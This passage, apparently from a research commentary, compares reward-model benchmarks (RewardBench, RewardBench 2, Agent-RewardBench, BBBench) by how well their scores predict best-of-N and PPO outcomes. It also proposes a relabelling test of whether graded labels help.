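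Part of the improvement comes from having more data. When Wen and colleagues kept the total number of answers the same, adding answers to each prompt was still generally better than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test grew. They also fixed the number of pairwise comparisons annotators would have to make and simulated mistakes in those comparisons. More answers per prompt then helped for best-of-N selection, though the benefit of adding answers diminished quickly when the number of comparisons was small. Adding answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

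For best-of-N selection, the choice of pairs mattered more than the number of answers. Scores on the original RewardBench pairs correlated with best-of-N results at 0.75, higher than any of the five-answer measures. Their correlation with PPO results was 0.61, lower than all of the five-answer measures.

RewardBench 2 doesn't show a large benefit from its four-answer format either, since it ranks the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment much as the original paired test does. Malik and colleagues also report that other tests predict best-of-N results well but training results poorly. For agents, Agent-RewardBench achieved its high correlation using only pairs, although it ranked only five critics, which were very different from one another.

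Sun and colleagues could test the value of grades more directly with the data they already have. They could score every critic on BBBench twice, changing only the labels, and check which scores better predict success on live tasks. The first scoring would use all four grades, and the second would merge optimal and suboptimal actions into "valid" and the other two grades into "invalid". If grades improved the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.05, as extra answers did for text, a dozen critics would be far too few to detect it.
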